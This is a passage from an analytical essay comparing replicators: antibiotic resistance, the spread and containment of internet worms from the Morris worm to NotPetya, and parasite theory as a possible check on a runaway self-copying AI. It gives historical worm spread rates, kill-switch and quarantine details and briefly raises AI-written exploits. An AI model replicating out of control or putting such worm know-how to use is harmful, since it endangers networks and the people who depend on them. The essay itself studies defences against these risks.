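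The attributable figure is the better measure of the harm done by bacterial adaptation, because many associated deaths have other causes too. In *Meeting the 2024 UN General Assembly declaration targets on antimicrobial resistance*, Laxminarayan, Limmathurotsakul and colleagues (2026) point out that a substantial share of associated deaths are among patients who never received the right antibiotic, because doctors misdiagnosed them or because the drug was unavailable or too expensive. Neither figure is net of the lives that antibiotics save, so neither implies that antibiotics have done more harm than good.

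Both estimates rely on statistical models to fill in for countries with no data, and the models may underestimate deaths from resistance among some patients. Yin Mo and colleagues followed almost 10,000 patients who had caught severe infections in 41 hospitals across Asia. Resistance accounted for 19.8% of the deaths, nearly double the 10.5% that earlier modelling implied, according to Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026). But in the hospitals in high-income countries, patients with resistant infections were hardly more likely to die than patients with susceptible ones. Resistance evidently does far less harm where patients can get good care.

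Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance in 2050, partly because the world will have more old people. They estimate that between 2025 and 2050, new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which have an outer membrane that keeps many antibiotics out, could prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance. Better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths over the same period.

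### What favours the defenders

People can reduce deaths from antibiotic resistance without eliminating resistance, by preventing infections. Among children under five, deaths from resistant infections fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, even though resistance was rising in at least the later years. Xinhua's *Antibiotic resistance rising among children worldwide, study warns* (2026) reports that an analysis of 106,000 samples from children in 82 countries and regions found that resistance rose in every region between 2004 and 2022. Naghavi and colleagues credit the fall in deaths to infection prevention, including vaccines, clean water and sanitation.

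Another advantage of vaccines over drugs is that they act before an infection has grown. If one in 100 million bacteria has the mutation, as in the earlier example, ten billion bacteria include about a hundred mutants. If a vaccinated person's immune system meets only a thousand bacteria, the chance that they include a mutant is one in 100,000.

Clean hands, disinfected equipment and separate rooms for infected patients lower the reproduction number of both resistant and susceptible bacteria. CDC estimates that cases of vancomycin-resistant enterococci in US hospitals fell from 84,800 in 2012 to 54,500 in 2017, and cases of methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* from 401,000 to 323,700. Deaths from resistance in hospitals fell by 28% between the agency's 2013 and 2019 reports, according to a talk by Michael Craig. But from 2012 to 2017, cases involving bacteria whose enzymes break down many penicillin-like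 drugs rose by about half, to 197,400.

Using fewer antibiotics also helps, but probably less than many people expect. The CDC estimates that about 30% of the antibiotics prescribed in American doctors' offices and emergency departments are unnecessary. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares antibiotic use with resistance in 114 countries and estimates that 10% less use would go with 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year, about 3% of the total in Naghavi and colleagues' estimate. Comparisons between countries can't establish cause, and where many people still lack antibiotics, restrictions could cause deaths. Many governments have also done little so far. Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against resistance, but The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern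 medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) reports that only 42 have one that is funded, in use and monitored.

People hope that using fewer antibiotics will make resistance recede, because resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than others when there is no drug around. If they leave 5% fewer descendants in each generation, their share of the population falls from a half to 1% in about 90 generations, which may be only days or weeks. If the difference is 0.1%, the same fall takes about 4,600 generations. Further mutations can also remove the disadvantage. On Baym and colleagues' plates, many resistant bacteria grew poorly at first, but more than 500 lineages in a single ciprofloxacin experiment then evolved back to full growth. Witzany and colleagues note that resistance can persist in the environment long after the drug has gone.

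Resistance sometimes recedes after an antibiotic is withdrawn. China withdrew colistin as a feed additive in November 2016, about a year after scientists described *mcr-1*, a gene that makes bacteria resistant to it, and enforced the ban from April 2017. The share of pig-farm samples containing the gene then fell from 81% to 23%, according to *Antimicrobial resistance interventions in the animal sector*. *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae* cites a survey of hospitals in 24 Chinese cities, where the share of people carrying bacteria with the gene fell from 14.3% in 2016 to 6.3% in 2019. The gene also became rarer in *Salmonella* from patients. These studies had no comparison group that went on using colistin, but the gene became rarer in pigs, in people and in several kinds of bacteria soon after the ban, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

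The ban worked quickly because colistin use on farms was a single large source of selection for resistance that one government could end. In other cases, the use of other drugs can maintain resistance after one drug is withdrawn. When chicken hatcheries stopped using the antibiotic ceftiofur, some resistance genes became less common, but they returned to their earlier levels or higher after the hatcheries switched to two other antibiotics. One likely reason is that genes for resistance to different drugs often sit on the same piece of DNA, so using any one of those drugs preserves them all.

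## The fast internet worms of 1988 to 2004

Code Red and Slammer, two of the best-documented worms of this period, infected most of the machines they could reach. A patch had come out before each worm did, but too many owners had not installed it. This happened even though computers ought to be a good case for the argument that defences come in time. Unlike a new antibiotic, a software patch can be ready in days, and a company can copy it to every customer at almost no cost.

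### How a scanning worm grows

A scanning worm finds machines to infect by trying internet addresses, often at random. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and most of them led to no machine or to one the worm could not infect. If 360,000 machines are vulnerable, about one random attempt in 12,000 succeeds. A copy that makes ten attempts a second then infects a new machine roughly every 20 minutes.

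As in the earlier example of a million computers, the number of infections grows exponentially at first and levels off as uninfected machines run out. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this logistic curve to the traffic from Code Red. The curve matched reasonably well, even though it leaves out patching and assumes that every infected machine spreads the worm at the same rate.

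Distance hardly slows such a worm. Cane toads had to cross the land between Queensland and Darwin, which gave places further west decades of warning, but a worm in California can reach a computer in Seoul about as easily as one in the next room. South Korea had the most infected machines after the United States in both the Code Red and Slammer outbreaks.

### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause widespread disruption on the internet on 2 November 1988. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research centres. The worm found new targets by looking up which machines each infected computer was connected to, rather than by scanning at random. It could run on only two types of computer. The University of Pennsylvania had no susceptible machines and later found records of 210 failed attempts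 at infection in twelve hours.

The often-quoted figure of 6,000 infected computers reportedly came from applying an estimated infection rate of 10% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the whole internet, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. A Harvard researcher who asked users elsewhere put the number at 1,000 to 3,000.

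Nobody measured the doubling time either. The worm started at about five in the afternoon and was on thousands of machines by early the next morning. Growing from one machine to between 1,000 and 6,000 takes ten to thirteen doublings, so if the spread took twelve hours, the worm doubled about once an hour.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives an hour-by-hour chronology of the response. Researchers at Berkeley noticed the worm at about ten on the evening of its release. Just before six the next morning, thirteen hours after the release, they posted a patch for one of the flaws. But the worm had other ways in, and machines with only this patch caught it again. A little over a day after the release, the Berkeley group had posted patches for both of the software flaws involved.

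The defenders relied on the network that the worm was clogging, and they found it harder to get the news out than to work out what to do. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions at 3:34 in the morning, but the network was so overloaded that it took more than 24 hours to reach people. Someone at Berkeley worked out how the second flaw let the worm in, but the colleagues who needed to know did not read the message for twelve hours. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the patches.

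Even so, most sites had removed the worm within two days. It is the only one of the three outbreaks that people clearly stopped while it was still going on. University computer experts did most of the work, through personal contacts and with little help from the government. A fault in the worm also helped them. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed down or crashed, so people noticed it within hours. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have stayed hidden for weeks or erased files.

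The worm destroyed no data, and the losses were mainly staff and computer time. The Harvard researcher estimated the total at $100,000 to $10 million. Clean-up cost $200 to $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*.

### Code Red, 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. A security company announced the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly, because a mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses. Researchers at the security company received records of its attacks on 13 July and analysed it overnight. When a corrected version began to spread on 19 July, the patch had been available for 23 days and an analysis of a nearly identical worm for almost a week.

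The corrected version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. At its peak it infected 2,000 new machines a minute. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, measured the spread by watching a large block of unused addresses. Since no legitimate traffic goes to such addresses, a machine that repeatedly tries to contact them is probably infected.

The worm then stopped spreading at midnight Universal Time, because its author had programmed it to spread only until the 19th of each month. By then it had already infected most of the machines it was going to find, so patches and filters did little to end the first outbreak.

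Newspapers and television widely reported that the worm would become active again on 1 August. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected machines each day to see how their owners responded. In the last week of July, the share with the patch rose by only about 1.5% a day. It climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned and infected about 275,000 machines in a day.

Some owners probably did not know that they needed the patch. The number of active infected machines rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening, as people switched off their computers and went home. Dedicated web servers run all night, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the victims were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Patching also varied widely by country. By 14 August, about 66% of the affected machines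 in Britain had the patch, compared with 20% in Korea and 13% in China.

The patches did slow the second outbreak. Staniford and colleagues estimate that each infected machine initially found about 1.8 others an hour in July but only 0.7 in August, which suggests that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen by more than half. The patching survey implies a smaller fall, and filters and disconnected machines may account for the difference.

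Code Red still spread, though more slowly. If a machine stayed infected for a day, the July rate gives a reproduction number of about 43. To bring that below one by patching alone, owners would have had to patch about 98% of the vulnerable machines. Code Red instead became endemic and returned each month. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, still listed it as active in 2003. Recovering from Code Red and related worms cost $2.6 billion, by one estimate.

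### Slammer, 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

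Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before it could attack, and most addresses never replied. Slammer did not need a reply, so each copy could attack new addresses as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, the average copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second, compared with about 11 for Code Red.

Moore and colleagues put Slammer's doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 after a little over sixteen doublings, or about 2 minutes 20 seconds. Logistic growth, which slows as fewer vulnerable machines remain, would reach 90% of them after about 2 minutes 45 seconds.

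The real worm may have taken several minutes longer. Ten minutes is an upper limit, because the researchers could not tell exactly when each machine was infected. But the measurements do show growth falling below the logistic curve after about three minutes because of congestion. If all 75,000 copies had kept up the early average of 4,000 infection attempts a second, they would have made 300 million a second. The highest rate across the whole internet was about 55 million a second, less than a fifth of that. Many copies had to share the limited capacity of the same connections, and some networks failed under the load.

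Slammer's 8.5-second doubling time is probably a little too long. It corresponds to an estimate that each infected machine found about seven new victims a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. But new copies start spreading at once, so at that rate the total doubles in about six seconds, and sixteen doublings take just over a minute and a half. Code Red's published doubling time of 37 minutes seems to have been calculated the same way, and about 26 minutes would fit its measured rate better. The correction widens the gap between Slammer's potential and actual speed, and leaves defenders with even less time.

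Within an hour, many network operators had begun to block the worm's traffic. This was easy because Slammer's messages were simple to recognise and went to a port (a numbered channel for a particular service) that few people needed. The filters relieved the congestion but, as Moore and colleagues point out, did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

| | Morris worm | Code Red | Slammer |
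|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 November 1988 | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Machines infected | 1,000 to 6,000 | at least 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Doubling time | about an hour (rough estimate) | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time to near saturation | unknown, but thousands by the next morning | about 14 hours | under 10 minutes |
| First patch | 13 hours after the release | 23 days before | about six months before |
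| Response on a large scale | most sites clean after two days | most machines patched after 16 days | filters within an hour |

Each of these totals took fewer than twenty doublings. Before defenders responded, the Morris worm had time to double nearly fifty times, Code Red more than 600 times and Slammer more than 400 times. Defenders responded to Slammer almost 400 times faster than to Code Red, but Slammer also doubled about 260 times faster, so they gained little.

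Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, caused airlines to cancel flights and interfered with elections. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later account by the same researchers, adds that the worm knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

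A quieter version of Slammer might have been even worse. If the worm had stopped sending after ten minutes, investigators would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and they might never have found many of the infected machines. People noticed Slammer, like the Morris worm, because it was so disruptive. How quickly defenders respond depends partly on how much trouble a replicator causes while it spreads, and these two cases don't show how quickly people would notice one that caused none.

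### How fast a quarantine would have to act

Since patching was too slow, researchers asked whether network operators could contain a worm by blocking its traffic. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated outbreaks among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy making ten attempts to spread per second, much like Code Red. They ran each scenario at least 100 times and counted the infected machines after 24 hours. Because chance strongly affects a worm's early spread, they based their results on the level that 95% of runs stayed below. Without any defence, the average outbreak had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines after four hours, but a few had infected more than 80%.

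The researchers compared two ways of blocking a worm. One cuts off each infected machine once the system has identified it. The other stops any message in which it detects the worm's content. They first assumed an ideal internet in which every machine took part and received each update at the same moment.

In this ideal case, cutting off infected machines kept the worm below 1% of its possible victims only if the system reacted to each infection in under 20 minutes. Each copy needs 20 minutes, on average, to find its first victim, so a machine cut off sooner infects fewer than one other on average (a reproduction number below one), and the outbreak dies out.

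Blocking the worm's content works better than cutting off machines one by one, because a single update stops every copy, including those on machines that nobody has identified. With content blocking, the system had two hours to react. The advantage disappears if every copy looks different, because each one then needs its own update.

The simulated worm also spread somewhat faster than the real Code Red. Each infected machine found about three victims an hour in the simulation, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 in the real outbreak. Defenders in 2001 would have had more time than in the simulation, but still only hours.

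The limits are much tighter for faster worms. If each copy makes 100 attempts a second, defenders must react within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10% by blocking the worm's content, or within three minutes by cutting off infected machines. At 1,000 attempts a second, even blocking the content works only if it starts within about two minutes. Slammer made about 4,000 attempts a second, but it had only about a fifth as many machines to find as the simulated worms did, so its speed was equivalent to roughly 830 attempts a second in the simulation. People could not have organised a response that quickly, so only an automatic system could have contained it.

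Blocking a worm quickly does not contain it if the worm can get around the block. Moore and colleagues also simulated a more realistic internet, using a map of more than 11,000 networks and the locations of machines that Code Red had infected. They kept the two-hour reaction time that had worked in the ideal case. When the customer networks in three-quarters of the mapped networks filtered traffic at their borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When only the 40 largest internet providers blocked it, the worm reached less than 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

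This is the most encouraging result in the study, because 40 companies could plausibly agree on a plan, unlike hundreds of thousands of computer owners. But it holds only for a worm about as fast as Code Red. If a worm made 100 attempts a second, blocking by the 100 largest providers could not reliably keep infections below 18%, even if they all reacted in less than a second, because about 1% of the routes between vulnerable machines remained open and the worm could spread through them for the rest of the day.

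The simulations leave out patching and cleaning, which would help the defenders over a longer period. They also leave out false alarms, although a system that reacts within minutes and without human approval will sometimes block legitimate traffic. For some services, that could do more harm than the worm. Slammer was easy to filter because few people needed the service it attacked, but Code Red attacked web servers, and the simplest way to block it also blocked ordinary web traffic.

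### What defenders built afterwards

The first lasting defence was the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. During the Morris outbreak, many people had not known whom to tell or whose instructions to trust. The Pentagon's research agency set up the team within weeks of the worm, after another break-in on 29 November 1988 persuaded it to act. The team's job was to coordinate the response to emergencies on two of the internet's main networks. In June 1989 GAO was still calling for a body responsible for the security of the whole internet.

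A response team can shorten the time it takes for a warning or a patch to reach people. This would have helped a great deal in 1988, when defenders lost much of the first day to undelivered messages, but it could not have helped during the ten minutes in which Slammer spread. Staniford and colleagues wanted a larger organisation, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that would also watch for new worms and research automatic defences.

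Network operators blocked traffic sooner with each outbreak. In 1988 the military cut the links between its network and the main research network more than 18 hours after the worm's release. During Code Red, a university network blocked incoming traffic about six and a half hours after the corrected version of the worm appeared. Many operators acted against Slammer within an hour. People improvised all of these measures and put them in place by hand.

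No one built the automatic, internet-wide quarantine that the simulations had suggested was needed. Some private networks began checking each computer's patches before letting it connect. But in 2010, seven years after Slammer, Scott Charney of Microsoft was still only proposing that internet providers isolate and clean infected computers (Schneier 2010, *Internet Quarantines*).

Firewalls did more to hinder later worms. A firewall can refuse connections that the computer did not initiate, so a worm cannot reach a vulnerable program behind it even if the owner has never heard of the patch. This could have protected the office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Windows XP had included a firewall since its release in October 2001, but Microsoft left it off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through large numbers of home and office computers. Microsoft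 turned the firewall on by default a year later, in an update called Service Pack 2. This was three years after Code Red and nearly sixteen after the Morris worm, and the change protected people only once they installed the update or bought a new computer.

A default setting works a little like inherited resistance, because it protects computers whose owners do nothing. It also protects them against future worms that arrive as unrequested connections. It gives less protection to a server that has to accept connections from strangers, or to a user who opens an infected email.

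Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, report that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. They say better security has since made this much harder. Such worms also declined for other reasons, such as attackers' growing preference for stealth, but a lone hacker could no longer count on finding hundreds of thousands of machines that would accept a connection from anyone.

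## Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

Large worms became much rarer after 2004 but did not disappear. Conficker infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and WannaCry and NotPetya caused great damage within seven weeks of each other in 2017. Microsoft had released a patch before each appeared, as it had before Code Red and Slammer.

### Conficker

Microsoft patched the flaw on 23 October 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule, because it feared someone would write a worm to exploit it. Conficker appeared four weeks later. On 20 November sensors run by the research institute SRI International were detecting about 3,000 infected machines an hour, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US government. The number began to rise at six in the evening and had reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning, doubling about every three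 hours. By late December the worm was on at least a million computers. In January about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

A second version, released on 29 December, also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. It turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked access to security companies' websites, so an infected computer could not easily get the fix.

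Conficker made each infected computer contact 250 web addresses a day for instructions, and the worm's author could take control by owning any one of them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, so they could register them first. An earlier attempt to do this against a different network of hijacked computers had failed after about two weeks for lack of money. This time Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the companies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees. When the group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had registered every address the worm would use for the next ten days.

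The author responded within weeks with a new version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' domains and let infected computers update one another directly. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the authorities in those countries to block the addresses. Most cooperated, but the group missed two addresses, and nearly a million computers received the new version. In April some of these computers began offering their owners fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it.

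The group kept the worm's author from controlling most of the infected computers, but it did not get them cleaned, which its members considered their biggest failure. Estimates of the number of computers infected at the peak range from about 5 million to 15 million. Asghari and colleagues tracked infections in 62 countries until September 2014, using records of infected computers that contacted the blocked addresses. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after the patch, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable computers. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every eighteen months.

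Nearly a million computers still had the Conficker worm after six years. Nearly seven years after it appeared, the security company Farsight Security was still routinely seeing more than 700,000 infected internet addresses, although one computer can use several addresses. Conficker was endemic in the sense that nobody had eliminated it, but the number of infections was slowly falling.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in countries that had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it. But the infected computers were still open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent and more serious threat, also appeared in records of Conficker infections.

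### From a leaked exploit to two outbreaks

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. By 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed one called EternalBlue, which could take full control of a Windows computer over a network without its user doing anything. The agency used it for spying for at least five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it. Halstead and Righetti reconstruct what happened in 2017:

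- Early in the year, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaws.
- On 14 March, Microsoft released a patch. Until then, about 400 million computers had been vulnerable.
- On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May, North Korean hackers' worm WannaCry began to spread.
- On 27 June, Russian hackers released NotPetya.

WannaCry spread by trying random internet addresses, as Code Red had, then encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in around seven hours. Halstead and Righetti give its doubling time as about 1.2 hours. At that rate it would have doubled fewer than six times in seven hours, so it would have had to start on about 4,000 computers to reach 230,000. It probably either had many starting points or spread faster at first.

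An odd check in WannaCry's code stopped most of the damage. Before encrypting a computer's files, the worm looked for a live page at a meaningless web address, and if there was one, it left the files alone. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address and registered it for a small fee. The security company Kryptos Logic estimates that this kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections.

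Nobody outside the attackers' team knows why the switch was there. Hutchins suspects that the worm escaped before it was finished, because the code contains errors. Or the attackers may have wanted a way to control it. The defenders were lucky, because a more careful attacker could have left the switch out.

Better software helped too. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and credited the system's built-in protections. Most victims were using Windows 7.

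NotPetya got into companies through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It then spread within their networks using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, along with passwords it found in the memory of infected computers. The passwords let it infect even patched machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but it made files permanently unreadable.

NotPetya infected about 670,000 computers, by one anonymous expert's estimate, and three-quarters of them were in Ukraine. It reached other countries through companies whose Ukrainian offices shared a network with the rest of the business. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data this way, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Ukraine's post office tried to shut down its systems when it discovered the attack, but the worm still infected 70% of its computers.

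| | Conficker | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of outbreak | November 2008 | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Time since the patch | 4 weeks | 59 days | 105 days |
| Computers infected | about 5 to 15 million at the peak | about 230,000 | about 670,000 |
| Main limit on the spread or damage | too few vulnerable computers left | the kill switch | no means of spreading between separate networks |

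### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. Both estimates are very uncertain.

The NotPetya figure relies on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses that eight companies outside Ukraine had reported, which came to $1.8 billion. They also compared the revenue of companies further down the supply chain with that of similar unaffected companies, and found a shortfall of $7.3 billion. The total may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies.

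As a separate check, Halstead and Righetti started from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack had cost 0.5% of the country's annual output. That works out at about $1,100 per infected computer. After adjusting for higher incomes in other countries, they arrived at $2.6 billion worldwide, about a quarter of their main estimate. They trust this figure less because nobody can verify the minister's claim.

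One estimate puts WannaCry's worldwide cost at about $1 billion, scaled up from an estimated loss of about £6 million at English hospitals. The same source gives an upper estimate of $4 billion, which assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. But a British government estimate put the health service's losses at £92 million. If the world economy had suffered in proportion, the total would be $68 billion. This is probably far too high, since the health service was one of the best-known victims, but it shows how much the total depends on the starting figure.

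The study also estimates that worst-case versions of these worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. By one method, if WannaCry had had no kill switch, no computer had been patched, and infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, the worm would have reached 24 million infections and $210 billion of damage after eight more hours, and $3.9 trillion of damage after thirteen. Halstead and Righetti consider such figures too high because growth slows as vulnerable computers run out, and defenders have time to disconnect their machines. Damage also rises more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work.

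Another method applies Ukraine's reported 0.5% loss to the whole world, which gives $408 billion. A third counts only the cost of replacing computers. A Ukrainian official said NotPetya had destroyed 5% of the country's computers, and the same share worldwide would be 100 million machines. The study assumes a cost of $500 per machine and gives a total of $25 billion, but 100 million machines at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

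In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's independently modelled a worm that spread by email and encrypted files at hundreds of thousands of companies. Its three scenarios cost between $85 billion and $193 billion, with about 30 million to 73 million computers encrypted. This supports the figure of about $100 billion for a worst case. But Lloyd's assumed a cost of about $2,600 per computer, much less than the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti use for NotPetya. At $2,600 each, NotPetya's infections would have cost about $1.7 billion. The two rates need not match, because cleaning many computers at once may be cheaper per machine, but the $10 billion estimate for NotPetya could be several times too high.

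### Why large worms became rare

The decline of large worms is the best digital evidence for counter-adaptation. Researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen appeared from 1999 to 2004, and individuals wrote, or probably wrote, at least eight of those. Only four appeared in the next nineteen years. Criminal groups launched Storm Worm and Conficker, and states launched WannaCry and NotPetya.

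The dataset includes a worm only if a public source estimated its damage at more than $800 million, and many of those sources are unreliable. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. If people later became less inclined to publish inflated figures, the decline would look steeper than it was. Halstead and Righetti found no sign of such a change, and regard the dataset as weak evidence that is more convincing when combined with what is known about security.

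Most of the early worms spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million computers this way in 2000, although it took one person only about two weeks to write. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that was blocking more than 90% of spam a year later. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule, which it said was a response to worms. After it changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. One study found that the average effort needed to write malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018.

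This hardening took about six years to have a clear effect, counting from Melissa, the first worm in the dataset, or about seventeen counting from the Morris worm of 1988. It was incomplete, as Conficker showed in 2008. But much of it, like the default firewall, also protected computers against later worms.

### Rarer, dearer and more complex exploits

As email worms became harder to spread, powerful exploits became more important. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on more than ten million computers. Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all used elite exploits, compared with only two of the thirteen early worms.

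Brokers pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for each such exploit, which they resell to governments. One broker's highest advertised price rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. The exploits have also become more complex. EternalBlue took full control of a computer by itself, but an attacker today would probably need to combine three or four exploits to do the same. However, the higher prices may partly reflect demand, since a break-in is worth more now that more business happens online.

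It is harder to show that elite exploits have become rarer. Halstead and Righetti looked for elite exploits that attackers were caught using before the software's maker knew of the flaw. They found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. They used an AI model to search the records, and no outsider has checked the results. Many exploits also stay secret for years, as EternalBlue did. The count suggests that elite exploits are scarce, but not that they are still becoming scarcer.

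### Attackers who preferred other methods

Worms may also have declined because capable attackers had more rewarding options. A worm that spreads everywhere draws police attention in many countries, and collecting ransoms from thousands of small victims is a lot of work. Conficker attracted so much attention that the criminals behind it reportedly found it "too hot to use". WannaCry's ransom accounts received only about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack.

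States have reasons to avoid releasing worms. Releasing one exposes an exploit that they could have used for spying, and the worm may also harm the state that released it. NotPetya, for example, infected many companies in Russia.

These reasons explain the restraint of governments and organised criminals better than they explain why individuals stopped writing worms. Some early worm writers seem to have wanted to cause disruption or show off their skill, so a lack of profit would not have deterred them. The more convincing explanation for why they stopped is that software became harder to exploit.

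### Whether the defence depends on scarce skills

Part of the protection therefore came from those most willing to launch a destructive worm being the least able to. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99% chance that, in a given year, at least one hobbyist hacker would launch such a worm if able to, but they give hobbyists almost no chance of developing an elite exploit. They put the most capable states' chance of being able to develop one at about 95%, but the chance that any of them would be willing to launch a destructive worm at only 3%.

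The Shadow Brokers' leak tested this by making elite exploits available to everyone. Two of the most damaging worms ever, WannaCry and NotPetya, followed within eleven weeks. Russia, and perhaps North Korea, may already have had comparable exploits and been saving them for spying, but even then the leak gave them one they could use in a worm without giving up their own.

Yet no individual is known to have launched a comparably destructive worm with the leaked tools. Another worm, EternalRocks, used seven of them but had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down after press attention. Building the rest of a worm evidently takes skill too, since even WannaCry's state-backed developers made many mistakes. Less skilled hackers may also have had too little time, because most computers had the patch within a few months.

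Some of the hardening would survive if these skills became common. Windows 10 resisted WannaCry even though anyone could download EternalBlue. But defences that depend mainly on the difficulty of finding flaws and writing exploits would weaken as that work got easier. Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026, and they expect a model that is good at this to be good at writing the rest of a worm too.

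## Programs that attack other self-copying programs

Replicators often acquire enemies that nobody designed. In Europe, for example, a virus weakened the fungus that was killing chestnut trees. If a self-copying AI ran out of control, something might similarly begin to live off it or compete with it, so people would not have to provide the whole defence. Evolutionary theory and a computer experiment give some support to this idea. The record is less encouraging on real networks, where people wrote the rival programs.

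### Why evolving replicators attract parasites

A genetic parasite is a replicator that relies on another replicator's machinery to copy it, as a virus relies on a cell. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that no evolving population of replicators can stay free of parasites for long. They imagine a simple molecule that carries instructions for building a copying machine, along with a tag that tells the machine what to copy. The argument then runs as follows:

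1. The tag takes up only part of the molecule.
2. Copying errors sometimes delete some of the instructions but leave the tag intact. The shortened molecule can't build a copying machine, but machines built by other molecules still copy it, so it is a parasite.
3. Shorter molecules take less time and material to copy, so the parasites multiply faster than the complete molecules.
4. A molecule would be fully protected only if the tag included all the instructions, because any deletion would then ruin the tag too. But checking such a long tag is costly and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Variants with cheaper, laxer checks take over, and parasites can arise again.

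If all the molecules mix freely, the parasites crowd out the complete molecules until nothing is left to build copying machines, and the system collapses. Parasites and complete molecules can both survive if the population is spread over separate patches.

Koonin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to more advanced defences. In their model, if hosts and parasites decay at the same rate, a defence keeps parasites out only when

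(1 + *e*) / (1 + *αe*) > *q*.

Here *e* is the strength of the defence, *α* is the burden it puts on the host, and *q* is how many times faster the parasite copies than the host. Suppose the parasite copies twice as fast and the defence has a strength of 3. If *α* is 0.1, the left side is about 3.1 and the defence works. If *α* is 0.5, the left side is 1.6 and the parasite gets in. No defence would work at that value of *α*, however strong, because the left side can never exceed 1/*α*, which is 2. Even when *α* is 0.1, the defence slows the host's copying by about 23%, so undefended hosts replace defended ones once the parasites have gone.

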